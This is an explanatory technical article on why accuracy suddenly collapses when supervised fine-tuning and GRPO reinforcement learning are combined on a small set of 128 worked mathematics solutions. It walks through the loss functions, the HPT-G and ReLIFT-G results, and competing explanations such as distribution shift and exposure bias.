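# Training collapse when imitation and reinforcement learning are mixed on a small set of demonstrations

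## How imitation and reward are combined in one training run

Large language models acquire their general abilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Post-training then adapts them to particular tasks, such as solving competition mathematics, mainly through two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions from an expert or a stronger model. In the form of reinforcement learning (RL) discussed here, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Developers have usually run SFT before RL, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that research from 2023 to 2025 moved towards pipelines that integrate the two.

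In some runs that applied both imitation and reinforcement learning to a small set of worked solutions, accuracy fell suddenly on all the training problems at once, partway through training. The cause is unsettled. Most of the proposed causes concern how the two signals combine in each update of the model's parameters, which depends on the two loss functions, their relative weight and the data each one is applied to.

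### The two losses

A demonstration is a prompt $x$ together with a full worked solution $y^*$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, with $\theta$ standing for its parameters. For a batch of $B$ demonstrations, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, use an SFT loss equivalent to

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log q_{i,t}, \qquad q_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y^*_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y^*_{i,<t})$$

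Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the $i$-th solution and $N$ is the total for the batch. The token at position $t$ of that solution is $y^*_{i,t}$, everything before it is $y^*_{i,<t}$, and $q_{i,t}$ is the probability the model gives to that token. At each position the model receives the expert's text so far, and training raises the probability of the expert's next token. A token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model was least likely to produce contribute most to the loss. The loss doesn't use the answer checker, so a model that solves the problem in its own style still incurs a loss for not writing the expert's version.

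For the reward side, most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt, the current model samples a group of $G$ answers, or rollouts, $y_1,\dots,y_G$. The checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

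The loss for that prompt, in the version that Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, use, is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{GM}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_1,\,1+\epsilon_2)\,A_i\big)$$

$M$ is the maximum answer length. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the parameters being updated, divided by its probability under the parameters that generated the rollout. It starts at 1 and drifts as updates accumulate. The clip limits this drift, but the SFT loss has no corresponding limit. With the clip settings of Yan and colleagues, $\epsilon_1 = 0.2$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.3$, a token in a correct rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 30%, and a token in a wrong rollout stops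 once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Take a group of eight rollouts.

| Correct rollouts | Average reward | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | (there are none) | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | (there are none) |

When two of the eight answers are correct, the update raises the probability of every token in those two and lowers it for the tokens in the other six, with each incorrect answer weighted a third as strongly as each correct one. When none or all are correct, every term in the sum is a ratio multiplied by zero, so the loss is zero for all parameter values. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and the eight long attempts do not change the model.

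Many implementations, including the original one, also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a correct rollout is then the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. This is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, when two of eight rollouts are correct and $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, when only one is, so rare successes are strongly reinforced. Dividing does not help when all the rewards in a group are equal. The standard deviation is then zero, the formula becomes zero over zero, and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, standard implementations set the advantage to zero.

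"No gradient" here means no gradient from the reward. The original GRPO objective also contains a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference copy of itself and applies to every group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates on them. The penalty holds the model near its starting point and provides no information about how to solve the problems. Zhang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both omit it, though Yan and colleagues' settings include a very small bonus for entropy (the spread of the model's next-token probabilities).

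Apart from clipping, the GRPO and SFT losses both move the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ for some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In GRPO, the model generates the text and the coefficient is the advantage. SFT uses the expert's text with a coefficient that is always 1, as *DeepSeekMath* sets out. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT is mathematically equivalent to RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for any other answer. This implied reward is largest when the demonstration is least probable under the current model.

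### Why reward alone is not enough

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts has equal rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $G = 8$, this is about 10% at $p = 0.25$, 92% at $p = 0.01$, and 100% at $p = 0$. The loss of signal is large in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics prompts, and for 51.4% of the prompts the eight answers were all wrong or all right.

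Developers can discard such groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full, but this can triple the computation, according to Yan and colleagues. They can also try to predict which prompts will give mixed results, as Koyluoglu does. Neither method helps with a prompt the model never solves, because choosing among prompts cannot create a gradient where $p = 0$.

A demonstration can provide a training signal even when the model has never succeeded on a prompt, because the SFT loss has a gradient wherever the expert's tokens have probability below 1. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 120 steps with either SFT alone or RL alone. They compared the copies on 1,000 validation questions, grouped by how many of eight attempts the original model had got right. SFT gained more on questions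 with no correct attempts. RL did better on easy and medium questions, and SFT made the model fail some questions it could previously answer. These results are a reason to use imitation on hard prompts but not on every prompt.

### One loss, one weight

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The supervised weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) instead puts separate weights $\alpha$ on the RL loss and $\beta$ on the SFT loss, which gives the same balance as $\mu = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of an update that comes from imitation can differ from $\mu$. At $\mu = 0.1$, the RL loss has nine times the weight of the supervised loss, but if every group in the batch is either all wrong or all right, the RL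 part contributes nothing and the whole update comes from imitation.

Methods differ mainly in when and where $\mu$ is large. Some compute both gradients at every step and update the model once using their weighted sum. Every update then includes some imitation, even late in training when imitation is no longer necessary, unless the developer lowers $\mu$ during training, as Zhang and colleagues do.

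Another approach sets $\mu$ separately for each prompt. The model attempts the prompt first, and its success rate determines whether that prompt gets the SFT loss ($\mu = 1$) or the RL loss ($\mu = 0$). HPT, the method of Lv and colleagues, works this way. A batch can still contain both losses, but on different prompts.

Developers can also run separate imitation steps between the RL steps, which is equivalent to switching $\mu$ between 0 and 1. ReLIFT, from Ma and colleagues, does this whenever it has collected enough prompts that the model failed and that have solutions. Opposing gradients then cannot cancel within a single step, but an SFT step can still undo part of the preceding RL updates.

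The older two-stage recipe fits the same formula. If $s$ counts training steps and $s_0$ is the step at which the developer changes method, then SFT followed by RL is

$$\mu(s) = 1 \ \text{ for } s < s_0, \qquad \mu(s) = 0 \ \text{ for } s \ge s_0$$

Imitation never resumes after the jump, whereas in the mixed methods it continues to train a model that RL has already changed, which is when the collapse appears.

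LUFFY, a baseline in many of these comparisons, belongs to a family of methods that doesn't fit the formula. It places the demonstration inside the rollout group as if the model had sampled it. With eight failed rollouts and one correct demonstration, the average reward is 1/9, so the demonstration gets an advantage of +8/9 and each failure gets −1/9. Without the demonstration, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would produce no gradient.

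Mixing may not be the better choice. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the two-stage recipe, with its software bugs fixed, beat all five mixed methods it tested on mathematics problems like those used in training.

### Two data sets, and two uses of the small one

Worked solutions take a lot of expert work to write. Yan and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which took 1,000 people with graduate degrees to write 2,500 questions and still has only brief rationales for the answers. Questions with a known final answer are far easier to find, for instance on mathematics forums. Yan and colleagues therefore train on two sets of problems. The demonstration set $D_E$ is small, with 128 problems and their full solutions in the main experiments. The answer-only set $D_I$ is the rest of a collection of about 46,000 problems, for which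 training uses only the final answer.

$D_I$ offers nothing to imitate, so the model can only train on it with RL. A developer can use $D_E$ for imitation only, with the expert's text as the sole target and no reward. Alternatively, the model can also sample its own answers to the same 128 prompts and receive reward for the correct ones. Each prompt then has two targets, the expert's solution and the model's own, which may be written quite differently. With a per-prompt switch, the two signals do not act on one prompt in the same step, but they can alternate as its success rate moves across the threshold.

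Yan and colleagues add the suffix "-G", for "gold", to runs that also apply RL to $D_E$. The sudden drops they report occurred in HPT-G and ReLIFT-G. Both ended with lower test accuracy than the same methods using $D_E$ only for imitation.

### What counts as a collapse

Collapse means an abrupt, large fall in training accuracy or reward. Writers use the word loosely, and several milder events can be mistaken for it.

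A model's performance often dips when it starts to imitate text unlike its own, then recovers as the same training continues. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell during the first few passes through the data, then climbed above its starting level. They saw a similar early dip in reward when they mixed SFT with RL.

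After its peak, the same fine-tuning run slowly lost a little test accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A gradual decline like this can appear on test problems while accuracy on the training problems stays high, whereas a collapse is visible on the training problems themselves.

Loss of entropy causes the most confusion, because the literature often calls it "entropy collapse". Low entropy means the model concentrates its probability on few continuations, so its rollouts resemble one another and it explores little, but accuracy can hold steady. Zhang and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply in one of their mixed runs, and they describe the likely result as a stable but mediocre solution. Training can also stall, with no rollout succeeding and nothing improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that RL "collapses" in that situation,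 although the model had made no gains to lose.

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL alone to call software tools. Reward dropped suddenly, and the model's average test score fell from 3.5% before training to zero. Its outputs had shrunk to a pair of formatting markers with nothing between them. Yet on a different benchmark with a different prompt format, the same model scored 24.75, close to the untrained original's 26.00. Training can therefore collapse without demonstrations, and a collapse in measured accuracy does not prove that the model has lost the underlying skill.

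How far accuracy must fall to count as collapse is a matter of convention. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) counts the training campaigns in which accuracy ends more than a set amount below its peak. For a 7-billion-parameter model under GRPO, 38% of campaigns qualified at a threshold of 0.2, 6% at 0.3 and none at 0.5, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. This measure also doesn't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline of the same size. Yan and colleagues set no threshold and instead present training curves in which accuracy on $D_E$ and $D_I$ drops abruptly and at the same time.

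## The recorded collapse on 128 demonstrations

The runs that collapsed, HPT-G and ReLIFT-G, were baselines in a May 2026 paper by Yan and colleagues. The paper introduced FEST, their method for training with very few worked solutions, and compared it with several earlier methods trained on the same small set.

### Design of the experiment

The starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The problems came from OpenR1-Math-46K, which includes a DeepSeek-R1 solution of at most 8,192 tokens for each problem. Yan and colleagues randomly chose 128 problems for the demonstration set $D_E$ and put the rest in the answer-only set $D_I$. Training ran for 600 steps with eight rollouts per prompt.

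They chose 128 demonstrations because earlier work used batches of that size, so one step covers all of $D_E$. Their recipe draws 128 questions from each set at every step, which over 600 steps amounts to 600 passes through $D_E$ and fewer than two through $D_I$. With eight rollouts each time a problem is drawn, the model attempts each demonstration problem 4,800 times and a typical answer-only problem about 13 times.

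After step 600, they tested each model on six sets of mathematics questions: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (30 questions each), AMC 2023 (40), MATH-500 (500), OlympiadBench (674) and Minerva (272). They report Avg@8, the mean accuracy over eight attempts at each question, and Pass@8, the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of those attempts. The overall average gives the six sets equal weight, so the 100 questions from AIME and AMC account for half of it.

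### When HPT and ReLIFT imitate

HPT, short for Hybrid Post-Training, chooses between imitation and RL afresh every time a prompt comes up. The rule of Lv and colleagues works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers, and the checker's marks give a success rate $P$.
2. If $P \le \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed threshold, the prompt gets the SFT loss on its demonstration. The eight attempts play no further part.
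3. If $P > \gamma$, the prompt gets the RL loss on the eight attempts, and training ignores the demonstration.

Lv and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$ for Qwen models, so a single correct answer is enough to prevent imitation. Higher thresholds allow more imitation, and they lowered the average test score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.9 at $\gamma = 0$ to 38.7 at 1/8 and 39.0 at 2/8.

Under this rule, the amount of imitation adjusts without a schedule. It is large at first, when the model fails many prompts, and shrinks as the model improves. When Yan and colleagues ran HPT with demonstrations for the whole collection, the imitated share fell to about 2% late in training while test scores kept rising. For any one prompt, though, the switch is sharp. The probability that all eight attempts fail is 43% if the model solves the prompt one time in ten, but only 0.4% if it solves it half the time.

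ReLIFT also looks for prompts with no correct rollout, but it postpones the imitation. In the version Ma and colleagues describe, every ordinary step is an RL step. When all eight rollouts for a prompt fail, the program stores the prompt in a buffer with a correct worked solution. Once the buffer holds $M$ such pairs, the model takes one separate SFT step on $M$ of them, and then RL resumes. The SFT step includes a small added term that favours higher entropy, so that imitation doesn't narrow the model's exploration too much.

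The buffer size $M$ controls how often SFT steps interrupt RL. Ma and colleagues recommend $M = 64$. Halving it to 32 lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.0% to 41.1% after 400 steps. They attribute the drop to SFT steps coming too often for RL to stay stable.

Both methods assume that every prompt the model fails has a worked solution. Lv and colleagues had one for every training problem, and Ma and colleagues used 8,640 in their main run. With only 128 worked solutions, that assumption no longer holds, and when the model fails a problem in $D_I$, it learns nothing from that visit.

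### The "-G" runs and their scores

HPT-G and ReLIFT-G add RL on $D_E$, which restores the original form of both methods for those 128 prompts. Two other runs use no imitation. Plain RL trains only on $D_I$, and RL-G applies RL to both sets. Together, the six runs come close to a controlled comparison of how $D_E$ is used in training.

| Use of the 128 demonstration problems | Run | Avg@8 | Pass@8 |
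|---|---|---|---|
| None | RL | 39.79 | 59.67 |
| RL only | RL-G | 40.55 | 54.84 |
| Imitation only | HPT | 38.75 | 58.10 |
| Imitation only | ReLIFT | 40.51 | 56.72 |
| Imitation and RL | HPT-G | 32.02 | 47.12 |
| Imitation and RL | ReLIFT-G | 38.19 | 55.52 |

Adding either signal alone to $D_E$ changed Avg@8 by at most about one point. If the two effects were additive, HPT-G would have scored about 39.5 and ReLIFT-G about 41.3. HPT-G scored 7.5 points below that and ReLIFT-G 3.1 points below, so the harm seems to come from combining the signals.

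HPT-G did worse than HPT on all six test sets. On MATH-500, which is large enough that chance matters little, HPT-G scored 66.70 and HPT scored 76.65. On AIME 2025, the scores were 3.33 and 10.83. ReLIFT-G also did worse than ReLIFT on all six, but by only one to four points.

The two cases also differ in Pass@8. HPT-G lost 11 points, so it could no longer solve many questions even once in eight tries. ReLIFT-G lost 1.2 points, roughly the effect of two AIME questions on the average, and it solved two more questions than ReLIFT on AIME 2025. Its Pass@8 is slightly above that of RL-G, which had no sudden drops. Yan and colleagues attribute RL-G's low Pass@8 to overfitting on $D_E$. Judged by test scores alone, ReLIFT-G looks somewhat worse but not broken.

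Even HPT-G's final score was about twice the average of 15.6 that Lv and colleagues measured for the untrained model on mostly the same tests.

### The training curves

The evidence for a collapse comes from the plots of training accuracy, since a low score at step 600 could equally result from a slow decline. In the plots, the accuracy of both HPT-G and ReLIFT-G drops sharply in the middle of training, on $D_E$ and $D_I$ at the same time. Yan and colleagues call these "sudden and simultaneous performance drops", but don't state at which step they begin, how deep they go or how much of the lost accuracy the models later recover. The final test scores can't show this either, because they come from a single point well after the drops.

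The fall in accuracy on $D_I$ is more informative than the fall on $D_E$ because the model never imitates on the $D_I$ problems. If imitation had only replaced the model's own way of solving the 128 demonstration problems with a less reliable one, accuracy would have fallen on $D_E$ but could have held steady on $D_I$. Accuracy also fell on the tens of thousands of problems in $D_I$, which were trained only with RL, so the damage went through parameters that all the problems share.

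Four of the methods apply RL to $D_E$: HPT-G, ReLIFT-G, RL-G and LUFFY, which places the demonstration inside the rollout group. All four reached nearly 100% training accuracy on $D_E$, but RL-G and LUFFY were much steadier than HPT-G and ReLIFT-G. Like those two, LUFFY uses both expert text and reward on the same 128 prompts, so that combination evidently does not always cause a collapse. LUFFY did become unstable, however, when Yan and colleagues raised its learning rate.

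### The proposed explanation

Yan and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, in two slightly different versions. In the main text, the instability comes from "rapid distribution shifts" that SFT causes on a dataset the model has already heavily overfitted through RL. In the appendix, SFT gradients make localised updates that conflict with a policy that RL has already heavily optimised, and possibly overfitted, on the few samples in $D_E$. In both versions, roughly, RL settles the model into its own ways of answering the 128 prompts, and the policy collapses when imitation abruptly pulls it towards DeepSeek-R1's text. They also write in the appendix that HPT-G and ReLIFT-G are probably less stable than RL-G and LUFFY because they give imitation a high weight.

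These statements combine several causes that could be tested separately: a shift in the distribution of the model's outputs, overfitting on repeated prompts, opposed gradients, and too large a supervised weight. No experiment in the paper separates them. Yan and colleagues don't report how far HPT-G's outputs shifted around the time of the drop, or the angle between its SFT and RL gradients. They conclude that the supervised weight should decay, and FEST, which has such a decay, trained without a collapse. But FEST differs from HPT-G in other ways too, and they did not run HPT-G or ReLIFT-G with a decaying weight as the only change.

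The hypothesis is also in some tension with HPT's rule. RL has overfitted on prompts that the model solves, and HPT doesn't imitate on those. With accuracy on $D_E$ near 100%, only the few prompts that the model still fails would trigger the SFT loss, so the disturbance would have to start from those few demonstrations and spread.

Once accuracy had slipped, however, the rule could turn a modest drop into a large one within a few steps. If the success rate on every prompt in $D_E$ fell to 0.1, about 43% of the 128 prompts, or 55 of them, would fail all eight attempts at the next step and switch to pure imitation. This is an inference from the rule, not something Yan and colleagues observed. A plot of how many prompts HPT-G was imitating just before and during the drop would provide strong evidence for or against it.

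ReLIFT has no such direct feedback, because its buffer delays imitation and groups it into separate steps. In the plain ReLIFT run, there was about one SFT step for every 20 RL steps. That may be why ReLIFT-G lost less than HPT-G, though Yan and colleagues don't report this ratio for ReLIFT-G.

### How much two runs can establish

Both collapses happened in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and with the same code. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of models and tasks as a limitation and attribute it to limited computing resources.

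The paper reports no second run of HPT-G or ReLIFT-G with a different random seed. The plus-or-minus figures in its tables, 0.81 for HPT-G and 0.77 for ReLIFT-G, describe the spread over eight rounds of test answers from one finished model. With eight rounds, the standard error of each average is below half a point, so sampling noise in the test can't account for a gap of 6.7 points, or even one of 2.3. (For plain ReLIFT, the table gives spreads of 8.69 on MATH-500 and 7.94 on OlympiadBench. These are probably misplaced decimal points, since every other method is below 1.5 on both.) The figures don't measure how much the outcome would change if someone trained the same configuration again, so they can't show whether the collapse would happen every time or only in, say, one run in five.

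The effect of the choice of demonstrations on HPT-G and ReLIFT-G is also unknown. Yan and colleagues tested FEST on three random draws of 128 problems and on a fourth, curated set, but they report the other two methods only on the first draw.

The baselines were also re-implementations. Yan and colleagues built all the methods they trained into one codebase derived from ReLIFT's, and they raised ReLIFT's learning rate to five times its original value because this improved its results. Sharing code makes the methods easier to compare, but an error in the shared code could affect both HPT-G and ReLIFT-G. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traced the weak SFT baselines in the LUFFY and ReLIFT comparisons to similar bugs in the training frameworks, though nobody has linked those bugs to the collapses.

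### Neighbouring cases

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the two runs by December 2026, but several other experiments are similar enough to narrow down the conditions under which training collapses.

HPT in its original form applies both signals to all 46,000 problems, so it is in effect HPT-G with a demonstration set several hundred times larger. Lv and colleagues report steady improvement from it. Yan and colleagues' full-data run, in which the imitated share shrank to 2%, also went well. These results suggest that the small size of $D_E$ and the repetition that comes with it helped cause the collapse. The comparison isn't clean, because Yan and colleagues used the official HPT code for the full-data run and their own code for HPT-G.

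Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with HPT for 50 passes over 255 problems, to track its accuracy on each problem. Both signals acted on this small set, and HPT did better on the training problems than SFT followed by GRPO. They mention no collapse. This is weak evidence against the idea that a small shared set is dangerous in itself, because the problems were different, drawn from the MATH dataset, and the training may have been too short. If repetition is the cause, 50 passes may be too few, compared with up to 600 passes over $D_E$.

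Training can also collapse on a large set of demonstrations. Ma and colleagues tested a variant of ReLIFT that takes an SFT step after every RL step, on the same batch, whether or not the model has solved the prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with all 46,000 demonstrations and write that it "quickly collapses". Its final average score was 23.8, compared with 52.6 for normal ReLIFT and 31.4 for the model before any training. On AIME 2024 its answers averaged 7,647 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. Long answers don't fully explain its score of 7.8 on that test, because a model that Ma and colleagues trained with SFT alone wrote nearly as much and scored 26.9. They suggest that conflicting objectives probably caused the collapse, but again they didn't test this separately. They document the collapse through final scores, so it is unclear how abruptly it happened.

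A small demonstration set may make a collapse easier to trigger, but a collapse can also happen with a large one. A model trained on 46,000 demonstrations collapsed when imitation was applied to every prompt after every RL step, but not when HPT's gate was used.

A high supervised weight can also do harm more slowly. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) describes training runs for data-analysis models in which the weight stayed high throughout. Reward rose briefly and then declined gradually, while entropy fell sharply. The paper calls this collapse, but the gradual decline differs from the mid-training drops in HPT-G and ReLIFT-G and may have a different cause.

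Abrupt drops do appear in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combines GRPO with on-policy distillation, where a teacher model gives a training signal for each token the student writes. The paper suggests that the teacher's signal may suppress successful answers at positions where it conflicts with the reward, which could leave all the rollouts for a prompt with the same reward. When the rewards are equal, only the teacher's signal remains. Something similar could happen in HPT-G, where a prompt whose rollouts all fail receives only imitation. The result isn't a replication, though, because this teacher responds to the student's own text, whereas a demonstration is fixed.

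*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) is the closest match in scale, using 128 problems with a teacher's solutions and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its SFT run is a baseline separate from the proposed RL method, so it doesn't test alternating the two losses.

Repeating the experiment directly would be practical. Yan and colleagues have released their code, models and datasets, and one 600-step run took them four to five days on two GH200 processors. Five runs of HPT-G with different seeds would take about three and a half weeks on the same machine.

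## Distribution shift caused by imitating another model's text

DeepSeek-R1 writes solutions very differently from a small mathematics model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, R1's answers to mathematics problems averaged 6,132 tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's averaged 659 before training. Imitation moves the model from its own way of writing towards R1's, which is the distribution shift in Yan and colleagues' hypothesis. The model's accuracy can fall if its old way of writing breaks down before the new one works.

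### The push on one token

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the expert's next token is $y$, the SFT loss at that position is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

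where the last term is 1 for the expert's token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the expert's logit with strength $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit with strength $p_v$. The downward pushes also add up to $1-p_y$.

An expert token with probability 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.99, so imitation pushes hardest where the model gave the expert's token a low probability. If the model had put 0.95 on a different token, that token receives nearly all of the downward push, even if it would also have led to a correct answer.

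The push can never exceed 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes disproportionately large gradients and unstable training to the weight of $1/\pi_\theta$ that the expert's text gets when SFT is written as RL. This weight is 100 at $p = 0.01$, but the formula averages over answers sampled from the model, which produces the expert's text with probability $\pi_\theta$, so the two factors cancel. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. The improbable token therefore gets about ten times the push of the probable one, rather than ninety times.

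The effect on other prompts depends on how far the parameters move. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ProFit* that the size of a token's parameter gradient is at least a positive constant times $1-p_y$, if changing the parameters can move all the logits independently. So improbable tokens always produce a sizeable gradient, but the proof doesn't show whether following it makes the model worse at anything else.

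Researchers also disagree about whether these tokens are worth learning. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core reasoning and interchangeable wording, then computed each token's probability under a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable wording. If R1's solutions are similar, the largest updates mostly teach style. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), which introduced LUFFY, argues that improbable tokens may contain reasoning the model hasn't learned. Both kinds of token probably occur, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that plain SFT treats them identically.

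### Exposure bias

During SFT, the model always continues the expert's text, but when it answers a question, it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A small departure from the expert's style can put the model in a context that no demonstration covers, where its next token is less reliable and may move the text further from the demonstrations.

Longer solutions give more opportunities for this. For illustration, if each token had a one in 1,000 chance of starting such a departure, an answer of 659 tokens would contain at least one departure 48% of the time, and an answer of 6,132 tokens would contain at least one 99.8% of the time.

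The harm depends on whether the model recovers from errors. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that a language model given 100 shuffled or random words to continue still produced text with basic language structure, which casts doubt on the idea that errors must build up. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a bound on accumulated error from imitation learning theory and found that errors do accumulate in text generation. Neither result settles the question for mathematics, where returning to fluent text doesn't help if an earlier step was wrong.

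RL should reduce exposure bias because the model learns from prefixes it generated itself. In a mixed run, exposure bias should therefore be worst while imitation dominates and fade as RL takes over. That would fit an early dip better than a drop in mid-training.

### Shift, readaptation and overfitting

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imitated R1, its accuracy on MATH-500 dipped, recovered and finally slipped a little. Zhang and colleagues explain the three phases as follows:

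1. **Policy shift.** R1's text disrupts the model's established response patterns, and exposure bias makes the damage worse.
2. **Readaptation.** The model now writes more like the expert, so its own prefixes resemble those in the demonstrations.
3. **Overfitting.** The model fits the limited expert data too closely, and its outputs become less varied.

Their other tests show the same pattern at two points in training. They compared one pass of SFT with the best SFT model they found by varying the learning rate and the number of passes. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. For tool use, they trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on BFCL, a benchmark of software function calls.

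| Measure | Before training | SFT, one pass | SFT, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC accuracy | 43.8 | 42.5 | 55.9 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 11.7 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Tokens per mathematics answer | 659 | 9,966 | 8,442 |
| BFCL accuracy | 46.2 | 34.0 | 69.8 |

After one pass, the model's mathematics answers were much longer than the expert's, yet no more accurate on AMC or AIME 2024. The model seems to have learned to write at R1's length before it could use that length to reach an answer. *Through the Valley* (2025) suggests the same reason for a similar drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 8,000 long reasoning solutions lowered its accuracy from 50% to 45%, while fine-tuning on 32,000 raised it to 66%, and the answers were then only about 4,000 tokens long.

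A model may not recover from this shift, however. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 33.1 to 22.5 on AMC when trained on the same 5,000 demonstrations that helped the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models are less able to absorb expert data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 demonstrations, as in the HPT-G and ReLIFT-G runs, might shift and never fully readapt.

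### Base and instruction-tuned models

If the dip occurs because training disrupts a model's established way of answering, a model without one should not show the dip. Zhang and colleagues used RL and SFT together to train a base model, which had only been through pre-training, and an instruction-tuned model, which had been further trained to answer requests in a particular way. They held the supervised weight $\mu$ at 0.1. The base model's reward rose steadily for 400 steps, while the instruction-tuned model was unstable. In their account, the instruction-tuned model already concentrates its probability on its own way of answering, so the expert's text forces large, disruptive updates, while the base model is still forming a policy and has little to unlearn.

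Another possible reason for the difference is that a base model starts with low reward, so even a serious early disturbance can lower its accuracy only slightly.

This result makes it harder to explain the collapse on 128 demonstrations by distribution shift alone. The model in those runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a base model, so imitation should have disrupted it little. Distribution shift alone could still explain the collapse if several hundred steps of RL make a base model's output patterns as fixed as those of an instruction-tuned model. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, since both of their models received imitation from the first step.

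### A weaker expert with a closer style

Distribution shift also means that the strongest model isn't always the best expert. For tool use, Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose concise answers are closer to those of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT followed by RL scored 77.7 on BFCL with Qwen as the expert and 76.1 with R1. RL alone scored 77.1, so imitating Qwen helped slightly and imitating R1 hurt slightly.

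The two experts differ in more than style. R1's long deliberation may be unsuitable for tool calls, where RL alone shortened the model's answers from 147 tokens to 118. Zhang and colleagues also judged closeness of style from sample answers, without measuring the probability that the small model gave to each expert's text. The comparison supports the general idea that a large shift hurts performance, but the loss here was only a point or two of final accuracy.

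### Changing the weight of improbable tokens

A more direct test is to change how strongly training pushes on improbable tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried a focal loss, which multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by $(1-p)^\gamma$ and so gives relatively more weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. They also tried importance weighting, which multiplies the loss by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the expert. The expert's probabilities are often unknown, so they set the denominator to 1, which leaves a weight of $p$. Treating each weight as a constant when computing the gradient, the pushes are:

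| Loss on the expert's token | Push at $p = 0.9$ | Push at $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Importance-weighted SFT | 0.09 | 0.01 |

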